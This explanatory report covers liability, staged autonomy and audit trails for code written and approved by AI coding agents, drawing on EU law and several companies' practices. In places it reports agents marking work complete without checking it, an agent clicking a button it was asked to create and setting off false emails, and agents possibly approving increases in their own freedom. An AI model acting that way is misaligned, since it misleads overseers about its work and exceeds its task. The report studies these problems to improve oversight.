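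Nobody has to prove that the company was careless, so a claim doesn't depend on who wrote the code or whether anyone approved it. The company can't escape liability by showing that a colleague read the change closely, and a customer has to show more than a lack of review to win. Human approval helps the company here only if it prevents the defect.

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

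| What the agent-written code does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The order limit costs merchants a day of sales | No, because lost sales alone aren't a covered kind of damage |
| An update to the shop's phone app destroys a customer's family photos | Yes, if the app was defective |
| The same update destroys a company's accounts | No, because the data is for professional use |
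| Software in a heater sold under the shop's own name starts a fire in a customer's home | Yes, and the shop counts as the manufacturer |

Merchants and companies whose losses fall in the "no" rows would have to rely on their contracts or on other national law. The EU once planned separate liability rules for AI, but the European Commission withdrew that proposal in October 2025, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

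Records matter in these claims because a court can order the shop to disclose evidence once a claimant presents a plausible case, and it will presume the product defective if the shop fails to do so. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The shop may try to rebut either presumption. Claimants have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and they must generally sue within ten years of the product going on sale. Farrag and Saber note that GitHub's audit log keeps review events for only 180 days.

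It is less clear whether the coding agent's provider could be liable too. If a supplier's AI model runs inside the shop's app and makes it defective, the model is a component and the customer can claim against its maker as well. An agent that only wrote the code is a tool for making the app, and the directive has no specific rule for that case. The shop could try to recover its costs from the provider, but its claim would be subject to the terms it accepted.

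A manufacturer also stays liable for defects that it introduces through updates, so a product that was safe when sold can become defective at any merge. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a related difficulty. Under EU guidance, a software update can turn a product into a new one, which needs a fresh safety assessment, if three things are true:

1. It changes what the product does in a way the original risk assessment didn't anticipate.
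2. It changes the hazard or increases the risk.
3. The company makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

A new button colour in the heater's app wouldn't qualify, but a feature that lets customers switch the heater on from another city might. The guidance assumes that products change in distinct steps, but agents may change them all day. A company that lets agents release updates freely needs a way to spot the occasional one that requires a new assessment.

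### Security and oversight duties

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, aims to prevent security flaws rather than compensate people for them. Article 13, which Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024) reproduces, requires manufacturers to design, develop and produce their digital products to essential security standards. They must also assess security risks and take the results into account from planning through maintenance. As adopted, the regulation applies these duties from 11 December 2027.

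A company may use agents for much of the work, but it can't meet these requirements by having someone approve each change without looking at the risks. A breach could also help an injured customer's claim, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes a product is defective if it didn't comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the customer suffered.

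The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Organisations that use these systems must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Farrag and Saber point out that the classification does not cover coding agents as such, so the shop has no duty under these provisions to supervise the agent that writes its order limit.

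The same agent could become high-risk in another use. In the July 2026 amendment to the Act, the European Union restates that an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under certain EU laws and that product needs a third-party assessment. An agent built into a lift to keep it from moving with the doors open might qualify. The Act also lists sensitive uses, including the evaluation of employees, so an agent could become high-risk if a manager had it rate developers for promotion.

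These duties don't apply yet. The amendment that delayed them took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. None of these three laws contains a general rule that a person must approve every change to ordinary software.

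### Liability for code nobody has read

Claims outside the Product Liability Directive often depend on negligence. According to a University of Cambridge lecture on AI-written code, the usual question is whether the engineer failed to exercise reasonable care. The answer can depend on whether anyone read the change. A company that skipped human review could argue that it took care in other ways, through good tests, close monitoring and quick reversal. That argument would be much harder to make if the company had an approval on file from someone who never opened the code.

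Seemann doubts that a good process would protect whoever signed off on the release. Even if agents make fewer faults than people do, a serious one could still get through, and Seemann imagines a judge telling the person who released the software, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you." A company looking for someone to blame would now point to that person, whereas it could point to the author when people wrote the code.

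In an earlier post, *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (March 2026), Seemann predicts how everyone else will avoid the blame. He expects AI companies to say they never meant anyone to use the model unsupervised, and managers to say they relied on their technical staff. He cites James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the company's emissions scandal.

That example shows that an engineer can go to prison for work done at an employer's request, but Liang took part in a deliberate deception, so it tells us little about a developer who honestly missed a bug. Claims for money are also more likely to fall on the employer. A Lawfare article excerpted in Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?* notes that employers share liability for the negligence of ordinary employees, which gives employers strong reasons to buy insurance and defend their staff. The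 article's alternative is to treat AI developers as professionals, like doctors, who would probably need their own malpractice insurance. If the law treated software developers that way, few would want to approve forty changes in an afternoon without reading them.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that users may have to pay for security flaws in generated code that they couldn't reasonably have found. Being unable to find a flaw should count in the user's favour in a negligence case. It helps much less under the Product Liability Directive, where a manufacturer has to show that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, not just that its own reviewer couldn't have.

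### When responsibility can move with the work

So far the customer seems to keep the responsibility however much work the agent takes over. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) offers a theory in which responsibility could move too, depending on how much it costs to check the result and whether anyone else can take over the duty to answer for it.

Reading figures off an invoice is easy to outsource, because the customer can check the result against the original and the provider can guarantee a level of accuracy. But a lawyer who files a court document remains responsible for it even if someone has verified every citation, because the duty belongs to the lawyer's role. Many jobs contain both kinds of work. For example, a company can buy a risk score for a new supplier from an outside service, but its own managers answer for choosing that supplier.

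For the shop, a routine update to an outside library with thorough tests is more like the invoice. A change to how the payment system handles refunds takes more work to check, and customers will hold the shop responsible for the result whoever wrote it. Under the theory, we would expect providers to take responsibility for the library update, but the terms Treude read suggest that providers don't yet, since those terms make the customer responsible for easy and difficult work alike.

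Hydari and Muzaffar expect responsibility to become easier to transfer as certification, warranties and insurance develop. Their precedent is automated investment advice, which grew within the existing American rules for investment advisers, with guidance from the regulator on supervising the algorithms. They haven't tested the theory, and they chose their examples to illustrate it.

They also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when business rules move from managed systems into informal instructions to an agent. If someone at the shop tells an agent to approve any refund under $50, that instruction becomes company policy. The shop is still accountable for every refund, even though the policy may have no owner, tests or history of changes.

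### Can an agent be the second person in an audit?

Financial audit is one of Hydari and Muzaffar's clearest examples of responsibility that stays with a person. AI can fetch invoices and flag odd transactions, but an auditor still has to reach the conclusion and support it with evidence that others can review.

Suppose the shop is a listed company, and one of its programs adds up monthly revenue for the accounts. A developer who could change that program and release it alone could inflate sales without anyone knowing. The auditor picks a sample of changes, asks for evidence that someone other than the developer approved each one, and finds that some were approved only by an agent.

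Whether that should count depends mainly on who controls the agent. If the developer can rewrite its instructions, or keep rerunning it until it approves, she is effectively approving her own change. Cursor addresses part of this problem by having the agent apply the earlier version of the approval policy, or require a person's review, when a pull request changes the policy itself. But an approving agent set up through Cursor's automations runs under the account of whoever configured it until the team moves it to a shared one, so the auditor might find that the developer authorized both the change and its approval. GitHub is stricter about requesters and doesn't let anyone who asks Copilot's agent for a pull request approve that pull request.

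An agent that the finance department controls and the developer can't alter would come closer to real separation, because it could stop her from acting alone, provided it can detect inflated revenue. An auditor might still refuse to accept it. The American auditing standards that Hydari and Muzaffar cite date from 2004 and 2010, long before coding agents, so the auditor would have to apply general principles about the reliability and source of evidence. The shop would be safer keeping a human approver for the revenue program, which is a small part of its code.

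### Slower releases or easier delegation

Clearer liability could speed up or slow down releases. A company that knows it will pay for a particular harm has a reason to slow down changes that might cause it. It can also insure against that harm or buy from a supplier that accepts part of the risk. When nobody knows who will pay, insurers have trouble setting a price, and some have begun to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary liability policies.

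Suppose an insurer offers to cover the shop's payment system for $40,000 a year if a person approves every change to it, or $90,000 if agents may approve them. Review costs $200 a change, as before. With 500 payment changes a year, the shop would spend $100,000 on review to save $50,000 on insurance, so it would do better to let agents approve them. With 200 changes, review would cost only $40,000 and be worth keeping. The break-even point is 250 changes. This assumes that the policy covers all the shop's losses, but insurance can't bring back customers who no longer trust the shop.

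*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that innovation in America tends to flourish where liability is limited, as with rocket launches and Covid vaccines. Software has mostly escaped liability as well. These examples support low liability, but they also support clear liability rules, because the companies involved knew in advance what they wouldn't have to pay for.

None of these sources measures whether a change in liability made software teams release faster or slower. The European Commission must report by December 2030 on how the Product Liability Directive is working, including whether companies can get insurance. An insurer could sensibly offer the shop separate prices for changes approved by agents and changes approved by people only if the shop tracked the failures of each group separately.

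## Staged autonomy: giving agents more freedom as their record improves

Records of how often agent-approved changes fail would help the shop as well as its insurer, because the shop could use them to decide which changes still need a person. This is the idea behind staged autonomy, in which an agent acts with less prior approval as its record improves or the stakes fall, and with more when they don't. A team that works this way does six things:

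1. It sorts changes by how much harm a fault could do and how easily the team could undo it.
2. It decides which checks each class of change must pass.
3. It lists what always goes to a person, such as access control, database structure and new outside libraries.
4. It releases each change to a few users first.
5. It watches for faults and reverses the change if they appear.
6. It gives the agent more freedom after a good record and takes freedom away after a bad one.

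Companies have published much more about how they sort changes than about how an agent earns or loses freedom.

### Sorting changes by possible harm

The length of a change is a poor guide to its risk. In *Review is the bottleneck now*, North (2026) points out that a 12-line change that adds an index to a database table with 50 million rows can lock the table and take the service down. A 3,000-line change that a program regenerated from an updated specification may carry almost no risk. At Rewind, where North works and which backs up other companies' data, agents look for problems in each change, and a short program with fixed rules then decides whether the change needs human review.

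In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates describes how Customer.io, a messaging company, sorts code changes into three classes. Routine changes, such as documentation and minor updates, need only basic evidence. Structural changes affect several parts of the program and need strong evidence, such as good tests and a plan for undoing the change. Critical changes, such as a new architecture, go to a person. Good tests don't move a change into a lower class, because they make a fault less likely but don't reduce how much of the program the change affects.

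Ona, which sells coding agents, has simpler rules. Stark (2026) explains in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* that a change can skip human review only if it has fewer than 1,000 lines. It also can't alter the database structure, infrastructure and CI settings, login and permission rules, audit logging and monitoring, or the format in which programs exchange data. An automated check applies these conditions because engineers classifying their own changes would be tempted to call them low-risk. A person still clicks the merge button, but nobody has to read the code first.

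Rewind always requires a person to approve changes to logins, permissions, passwords and encryption, and any change to who can approve future changes. Without the rule about approvers, an agent could approve an increase in its own freedom. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a GitHub check that, much like Cursor's agent, guards against this by reading the approval policy from the main version of the code. If several rules fit a change, the check applies the strictest.

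*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the Anthropic team uses an automated classifier to decide whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvals. Some parts of the code always need human approval. Whoever merges a change is responsible for it, under the team's rule "You land it, you own it". Osmani, a leading advocate of named ownership, co-wrote the account, so he accepts that some changes need no separate human approval. New features go first to Anthropic's employees, then to customers who chose the latest version, and later to those on the stable version.

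### How Meta's agents earn and lose freedom

The most detailed promotion rules come from Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning model that scores how likely each change is to cause an incident. A threshold of P20 lets through only the safest 20% of changes, and P50 lets through the safest 50%.

Many of Meta's agents work from runbooks, which are saved prompts for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. Meta keeps a separate record for each runbook. Before a runbook's changes can merge without a person, it must have gone 60 days with no incidents, few reversals and few rejections by human reviewers. It must also have produced enough merged changes to judge it by. Runbooks with a strong record get the P50 threshold, and others get P20. Changes written by people have a default threshold of P5, presumably because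 a person's change could do anything, while a runbook does the same narrow job each time.

As well as a good score, a change needs a reviewing agent to judge every part of it safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. The change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it. Meta caps each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, which limits the damage a faulty one can do before someone notices. It permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. Code covered by American financial reporting law always goes to a person, as the shop's revenue program would.

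### Approving on condition

A team can also keep the human reviewer and remove some of the waiting. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a "Conditional LGTM" (looks good to me) used in Google Cloud's Office of the CTO. A reviewer approves a pull request on condition that its tests pass, which saves colleagues in distant time zones a 12-hour delay. Each pull request also has an AI-written summary of what it changes, what might break and how risky it is. Boonstra gives no figures for the effect on speed or faults.

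Suppose a reviewer reads the code for the shop's order limit at the end of her day and asks for one more test, with several customers in one office. She can approve the change on the condition that this test passes. But if the test fails and an agent rewrites half of that code overnight to make it pass, her approval covers code she has never seen. The shop should cancel a conditional approval if the developer or agent changes anything except the tests.

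Meta lets engineers release some changes as soon as they pass the automated checks, and a colleague reviews the code later. Engineers don't have to wait for the review, but it still takes as much work, and customers may encounter a fault before the reviewer finds it.

Boonstra also describes an accident that none of these rules for merging would have prevented. Someone asked an agent that could act without approval to create a button. The agent clicked the button, which connected it to an old email agent with no safeguards, and fifty colleagues got false emails. The task looked harmless and the code may have been fine, so a team has to limit what an agent can do while it works, as well as what it can merge.

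### A three-class scheme for the shop

The shop might sort its changes like this:

| | Routine | Ordinary | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Styling, tests, page text other than prices and legal terms | Order limit, search, checkout layout | Payments, access control, database structure, new libraries, the approval rules |
| Likely harm from a fault | Small | Lost orders until someone reverses it | Large or irreversible |
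| Who approves at first | An agent | A person | A person |
| Release | To everyone | To 1% of customers for a day, then everyone | To 1% of customers, with a tested recovery plan |
| After 300 clean changes | No change | An agent approves, and people read a sample | No change |
| After a serious fault | A person approves until the team finds the cause | A person approves, and the count restarts | The team stops similar changes until it finds the cause |

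Suppose agents could produce 80 routine, 28 ordinary and 12 protected changes a day, and the shop's reviewers could understand 20 a day. After the 12 protected changes, the reviewers have time for eight ordinary ones, so the shop limits its agents to eight ordinary changes a day. A reviewing agent also gives a verdict on each of the eight, but at this stage the verdict has no effect.

The shop counts a failure when a person finds a fault in a change that agent would have approved, or when a fault turns up after release. It shouldn't count only the faults that reached customers, because the human reviewer may have removed the others, and the shop is about to stop using that reviewer. At eight changes a day, reaching 300 clean changes takes 38 working days. The agent can then approve all 28 ordinary changes a day, and people read a random eight of them.

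Rewind and Vercel both started with verdicts that had no effect. Rewind ran this trial for a week and required people to agree with at least 90% of the verdicts before the verdicts could take effect. According to North, people agreed with about 99%. But agreement is weak evidence if people barely looked, and at Vercel more than half of human approvals had come without a comment.

A team should also decide in advance what would make it stop a trial. Vercel planned to end its trial if the share of reversed changes passed 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%, or if its engineers turned against the new process. An overall limit like this can miss a problem in one class of changes. Suppose 60% of changes are low-risk, and the share of those that developers reverse rises from 0.4% to 4%. The overall share would rise from 1.7% to only about 3.9%, so the trial would continue. Vercel also set a separate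 limit of 1% for its unreviewed changes, which would have caught this problem.

### How much a clean record proves

The shop's choice of 300 clean changes comes from a short calculation. If every change has the same chance p of failing, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance that n changes in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

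(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 changes without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, but if it were 1%, only about one agent in 20 would get through 300 changes without a failure.

Companies' published records look less impressive after this calculation. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that developers reversed none of just over 100 agent-approved changes in a pilot, which supports a reversal rate below about 3%. Customer.io's 500 changes without an incident support an incident rate below 0.6%. Vercel's 671 unreviewed changes without a reversal support a reversal rate below 0.45%, or 0.6% by the more cautious formula Vercel used.

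The rule can also hold back a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 changes without a failure. A team can allow for bad luck by accepting one failure in a longer record. The upper bound is then about 4.7 ÷ n, so the agent would need roughly 475 changes to show a failure rate below 1%.

All this depends on the next changes being like the last ones, and there are several reasons they may not be:

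- **A new model version.** The record belongs to the old model. Ona treats a change of model as a material change to its approval policy, and Rewind lists a model upgrade that quietly worsens the agent's judgment among its 13 main risks. The shop could first run the new model on old changes with known faults, and then put it through a shorter trial.
- **A different task.** Three hundred clean changes to the search page tell the shop little about how an agent will handle refunds. This is a good reason to keep a record for each kind of job, as Meta does.
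- **Linked failures.** When Rewind updates one of its internal libraries, dozens of programs each get a one-line change to use the new version. If the library is faulty, they may all fail together. Suppose 300 clean changes came from ten such updates. The shop then has closer to ten independent results than 300, and the upper bound is about 26%.
- **Faults that take time to appear.** An agent that makes 100 changes a day can finish 300 in three days, before customers have found anything wrong. A minimum period, like Meta's 60 days, helps with this.

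The same arithmetic applies to a release to a few users. If 500 customers use the new order limit for a day without trouble, the shop can conclude that faults probably affect fewer than 0.6% of customers. But a fault that affects one customer in 1,000 would more likely than not go unseen.

Dangerous changes are also the hardest to build a record on. If the shop makes 500 payment changes a year, 3,000 clean ones would take six years, and the shop would have replaced the model long before then. To show that a ruinous fault occurs in fewer than one change in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 clean changes. A good record can therefore justify more freedom when changes are frequent and faults do little damage, but hardly ever when one fault could ruin the company. For those changes, the shop has to rely on people and on limits that hold whatever the agent does.

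### Why an agent isn't quite like a new employee

Managers do something similar with people. A new developer gets small tickets, and a colleague reads everything she writes. After some months she handles larger changes and joins the on-call rota. Meta requires its software engineering interns to have worked there for 60 days before their changes can skip review, the same period over which it judges a runbook.

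But the new developer will be the same person next month, whereas the company that supplies an agent can replace its model overnight. Her work on small tickets also shows her colleagues whether she is careful and admits what she doesn't know, which helps them judge how she would handle the payment code. An agent that does well at one job may do badly at another that looks similar. The developer also makes her mistakes one at a time, while a hundred sessions of the same model can make the same mistake in an afternoon.

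She should also ask for help when a task is too hard for her. Some evidence suggests that agents do this too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

Agents have one advantage over new employees in earning trust. Before giving an agent any freedom, a team can test it on a thousand old changes with known faults, which would be too many to ask of a person.

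### How much freedom users give Claude Code

The same study shows how people give agents freedom when no company policy sets the stages. By default, Claude Code asks the user for approval before each action, but users can let it run without asking. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving tool to compare newer and more experienced users who had signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

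Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something went wrong.

That is plausible, but people who complete 750 sessions in a few months are unusually keen and may have trusted the agent more from the start. Some of the increase may also come from users eventually changing a default setting. More importantly, Anthropic measured how experienced the user was, not the agent's record with that user, so the study can't show that the agent had earned the extra freedom. The study also covers only actions during a session, such as running a command, not approval to merge.

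A later test suggests that the approvals these users gave up weren't protecting them much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and swapped a clearly dangerous command into one permission request. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose might do better, though real users approve 97% of permission requests.

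In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This reduces the agent's autonomy, but the decisions then fall to people, who did much worse than the check in Anthropic's own test. Users might pay more attention to a sudden run of requests than to routine ones, though the test didn't cover that. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

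### Wrong scores, split changes and pressure for speed

Any risk score will put some dangerous changes in the safe class. Adams and colleagues give an example setting in which Meta's model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose the shop had a model that good, and 20 of its 10,000 changes would cause an incident:

| | Changes | Cause an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
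| Flagged as risky | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 8 | 0.09% |

A flagged change is about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, so the score is worth having. But eight of the 20 incidents would still come from changes the model did not flag. Vercel's classifier also labelled 7% of changes affecting data integrity and 8% of those affecting security as low-risk. Fixed rules about particular files can catch some of the changes that a model misses, which is why Vercel and Rewind use both.

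Developers or agents may also split a large change to stay under a limit. Companies often want large changes split. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has its agent refuse large pull requests and ask for smaller ones, because people can understand and reverse those more easily. But changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent could add a new refund calculation that nothing uses yet, connect it to the checkout behind a switch that is off, and then turn the switch on. Vercel counts changes behind a switch that is off as low-risk, which is reasonable only if someone treats turning it on as a risky change. The shop could score all the changes for one ticket together. Rules that protect particular files also work, however small each change is.

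Pressure for speed may be harder to resist, because a company can relax a threshold without anyone breaking a rule. Osmani lists lowering the quality bar among the options for a team whose checks can't keep up with its agents. Intercom mentions a goal of having AI approve more than 50% of pull requests. Meta moved a threshold from P25 to P50, and one of its organisations now in effect relies on the reviewing agent instead of the score for changes by bots. These may all be sensible decisions. Adams and colleagues report that reversals and incidents stayed low after Meta's change, though they had no comparison group.

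A company can make it harder to relax a threshold for the wrong reasons by giving the decision to someone who isn't judged on speed. Ona requires approval from its head of product design and engineering, who is probably judged on speed. A company could instead have the threshold tighten automatically when failures rise, so that someone would have to defend keeping it loose.

### What happened to speed and faults

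Several companies have reported results after letting agents approve some changes:

| Account | Speed | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9 | No reversals among 671 unreviewed changes |
| Bates, Customer.io | Median time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes for agent-approved changes | No incidents among 500 or more |
| Stark, Ona | Median lead time fell from 4.1 hours to 1.1 | Not reported |
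| North, Rewind | Not reported | No reversals or incidents in a very small sample |
| Adams and colleagues, Meta | Median review time 35% shorter than for human-reviewed changes | A third as many reversals and a fiftieth as many incidents per change |
| Wang, Anthropic | Merged changes more than doubled from June to September 2026 | Share reversed fell by more than 40% |

The evidence on waiting time is fairly strong. At Ona, the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes as soon as the agent began approving changes. The company changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time, so the new policy may not explain all of the reduction in lead time.

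The evidence on faults is weaker. Meta's system approves only changes that already look safe, so they would cause fewer incidents than the rest even if nobody checked them. Its paper reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. Intercom reports that developers reversed 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend, against 5.39% of human-written ones, but this groups changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them.

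If merged changes at Anthropic had exactly doubled and the share reversed had fallen by exactly 40%, developers would have reversed 20% more changes in total, despite the lower failure rate. Wang doesn't separate the effect of the approval rules from that of better models and tests.

The closest thing to a fair comparison comes from Vercel, where some engineers asked for reviews of low-risk changes that didn't require them. Developers later reversed two of the 513 reviewed changes and none of the 671 unreviewed ones. If the two reversals were distributed at random among all 1,184 changes, both would be in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Engineers may also have asked for reviews when they were less sure of their work. This is good evidence that skipping review of low-risk changes didn't cause a large rise in reversals at Vercel, but it can't show that review made no difference.

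None of these companies compared agents that earned freedom through their record with agents whose limits stayed fixed. We have some evidence that sorting changes by risk speeds up delivery, but no measurement of what the promotion and withdrawal rules add.

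## Audit trails: recording what an agent did and who checked it

A company that gives agents more freedom as their record improves has to keep that record, and it will need much the same information after a failure. TODO Group (2026), an association for people who run companies' open-source offices, describes a typical case. An agent's change fixes a real bug and passes its checks, and a maintainer merges it. Months later, an auditor, a customer or the security team wants to know how the change came about.

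If someone asked the online shop about its order limit, the commit and the approval would answer only part of the question:

| Question | What an ordinary commit and approval show |
|---|---|
| What changed, and when? | All of it |
| Which agent and model wrote it? | Nothing, unless a person or tool added a label |
| On whose instructions? | An account name, and perhaps a ticket, but not the prompts |
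| With which tools? | Nothing |
| Under which rules? | Any rule files in the repository, but not whether the agent read them |
| Which checks ran? | The CI results, for as long as the platform keeps them |
| Who checked it? | The account that approved it, but not what its owner examined |

An audit trail is a lasting record that links a change to the agent, instructions, checks and people behind it. Much of this information already exists, but it is stored in separate places and often kept only briefly.

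### Labels on commits

The easiest record to keep is a line in the commit message. Claude Code adds one that credits Claude as co-author and names the model. Researchers can search for these lines, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected 7.8 million such commits from 13 months of public activity. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) used labels and account names to find AI-written commits in 6,699 repositories, then examined which quality problems those commits had introduced or fixed. A company could study its own agents' faults in the same way.

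Spinellis (2026), in *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, proposes a fuller set of labels covering the tool, the model, each prompt, the number of tokens used and the AI's role, such as fixing a bug or reviewing code. Developers could put these in a Git note, which is text attached to a commit, to keep the visible message short.

Authorship labels mean different things in different tools. Claude Code's label, which users can turn off, lists the agent as a co-author, while GitHub's cloud agent appears as the author, with the person who set the task as co-author. Farrag and Saber found no standard label for agent authorship in the Git and GitHub documentation they collected.

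Missing labels are a bigger problem because, as *AgenTag* (2026) points out, an account name alone doesn't reliably show who wrote a change. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports an audit of a project that used agents to write computer-checked mathematical proofs. The audit found explicit signs of an agent on 788 of 2,778 commits (28.4%). The true share is higher because early sessions used the host computer's Git account and added no label.

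Asking people to disclose AI use doesn't seem to help much, as the Linux kernel's developers also found. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked at eight mainstream scientific Python projects that all ask for disclosure. At the median project, only 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 included one. Some contributors may not have used AI, but the paper treats its figures as a lower bound on AI use. A few diligent people don't make a project's records complete either. In one project where half of the commits disclosed AI use, a single maintainer had written 1,107 of the 1,145 that did.

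Newer tools record AI authorship line by line without relying on anyone's memory. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* describes an extension, now part of OpenAI, that links each AI-written line to the agent, model and prompt behind it. *Tracybot* (2026) adds an "AI Blame" view to a popular code editor that lets developers click a line to see the exchange that produced it. With either tool, a colleague asking about the order limit a year later could at least see what the developer had requested.

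### Signed build records

Software companies already use signed records to protect the steps between source code and a finished program. A tool computes a short fingerprint of a file, called a digest, which changes if anyone alters the file. The tool then signs the digest with a secret key, so anyone can verify that the holder of that key signed this exact file.

Kainan and Hershman describe how three systems that build on this fit together. With in-toto, each step in making a program produces a signed statement, so a customer can check that the expected steps took place. SLSA uses the same format to record how a program was built. Sigstore makes signing easier by tying short-lived keys to identities people already have, and records the signatures in a log that others can inspect.

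The shop could use these systems to prove that the program on its servers came from a particular commit and went through its usual build process. That would help if the shop suspected someone had tampered with the program after the merge. It wouldn't help with a bad order limit, because a sound build process can still build a faulty commit. Farrag and Saber note that none of the three systems establishes that a person reviewed the change.

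### Session logs

Session logs come closest to recording how an agent made a change. Since March 2026, each commit from GitHub's cloud agent has included a permanent link to the session log (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). The log shows the agent's written reasoning, the tools it used and how it tested its work. Developers can also ask questions about old sessions in a chat window (GitHub, *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions*, 2026).

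Logs from other companies' agents take more effort to collect. GitLab, a rival platform, added a view in October 2026 that can also show sessions from Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. But Lee (2026), who sells a competing product, points out in *A Dashboard Shows You the Agent. It Doesn’t Prove the Change* that a company has to set this up and that audit storage is off by default.

A small team can enforce a simpler version itself. *Aether.jl* (2026) describes a simulation program whose developers use a script to reject any commit that changes code without adding to a session journal. Each entry names the tool and exact model, quotes the main prompts and summarises what the agent produced. The script runs in Git itself, so it applies equally to Claude Code, Codex and people.

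In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026), two Intel engineers, analysed real logs from 45 coding sessions between April and October 2026, which included 20,577 tool uses. They estimate that in 23.4% of the stretches of work in which an agent edited code, nothing independently checked the code after the last edit (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, and for 186 of them (57.8%) the logs showed no check between the edit and marking the item complete.

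An agent's statement that it has finished is therefore poor evidence that the work was checked, while a log lets a reviewer see whether it was. The code may still have been correct, and CI may have tested it later.

### Agentic Process Evidence

Kainan and Hershman want to bind session logs to commits with the same kind of signed statement that in-toto uses for builds. Their proposal, Agentic Process Evidence, has five parts:

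1. A collector saves a log of each session, including the prompts, the agent's written reasoning and replies, and its tool calls with their results.
2. When someone commits the code, the collector lists every session that edited it and computes a digest of each log.
3. It signs a statement about the commit that contains those digests, along with the model, tools, ticket, owner and reviewers.
4. A program compares the statement with the company's rules, such as a list of permitted models. For rules in ordinary language, such as architecture guidelines, a language model can read the logs and give a verdict.
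5. Before the merge or release, a gate checks the signature, the logs and the verdicts, and it blocks the change if anything is missing.

The second part is harder than it looks because several sessions may contribute to one change. Khan and Kumar K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one reused the other's files, typically more than a week later. Linking sessions less than ten minutes apart would have caught only six of these pairs, so the collector has to track which files each session touched.

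GitHub treats a skipped check as passed, so the gate must report a failure when the evidence is missing. Otherwise, a change with no record would pass.

The paper's worked example happens to resemble the shop's order limit. A developer, Ada, has a ticket asking for a rate limit on new orders. She and her agent add a token bucket, which gives each customer a supply of tokens that refills at a steady rate and takes one for every order. The signed statement includes these fields:

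| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Subject | Commit bf02510 |
| Provider | Cursor 3.5.33, running Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Requirement | Ticket FIN-3678, a rate limit on new orders |
| Session logs | Three, each with its digest |
| Tools | Reading files, writing files, and listing the order service's routes |
| Context | The development and architecture guidelines |
| Owner | Ada |
| Reviewers | Ada |
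| Result | Completed |

The statement supplies most of the information missing from the commit and approval. Kainan and Hershman also print the first of the three logs. It shows the agent taking about a minute to open the guidelines, look up the route for new orders, write the file and report that it has added the limit. An investigator could follow each step and would notice that the agent ran no tests in this session.

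Ada is both owner and reviewer. The statement describes the commit before its pull request review, so a colleague may still read the commit. But if the shop required only a named reviewer, Ada's check of her own agent's work would be enough. The shop would need to require a reviewer other than the owner, which a program can check by comparing the two fields.

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that follows that principle under nuclear quality standards. Whoever directs the agent counts as the author, so someone else has to verify the work.

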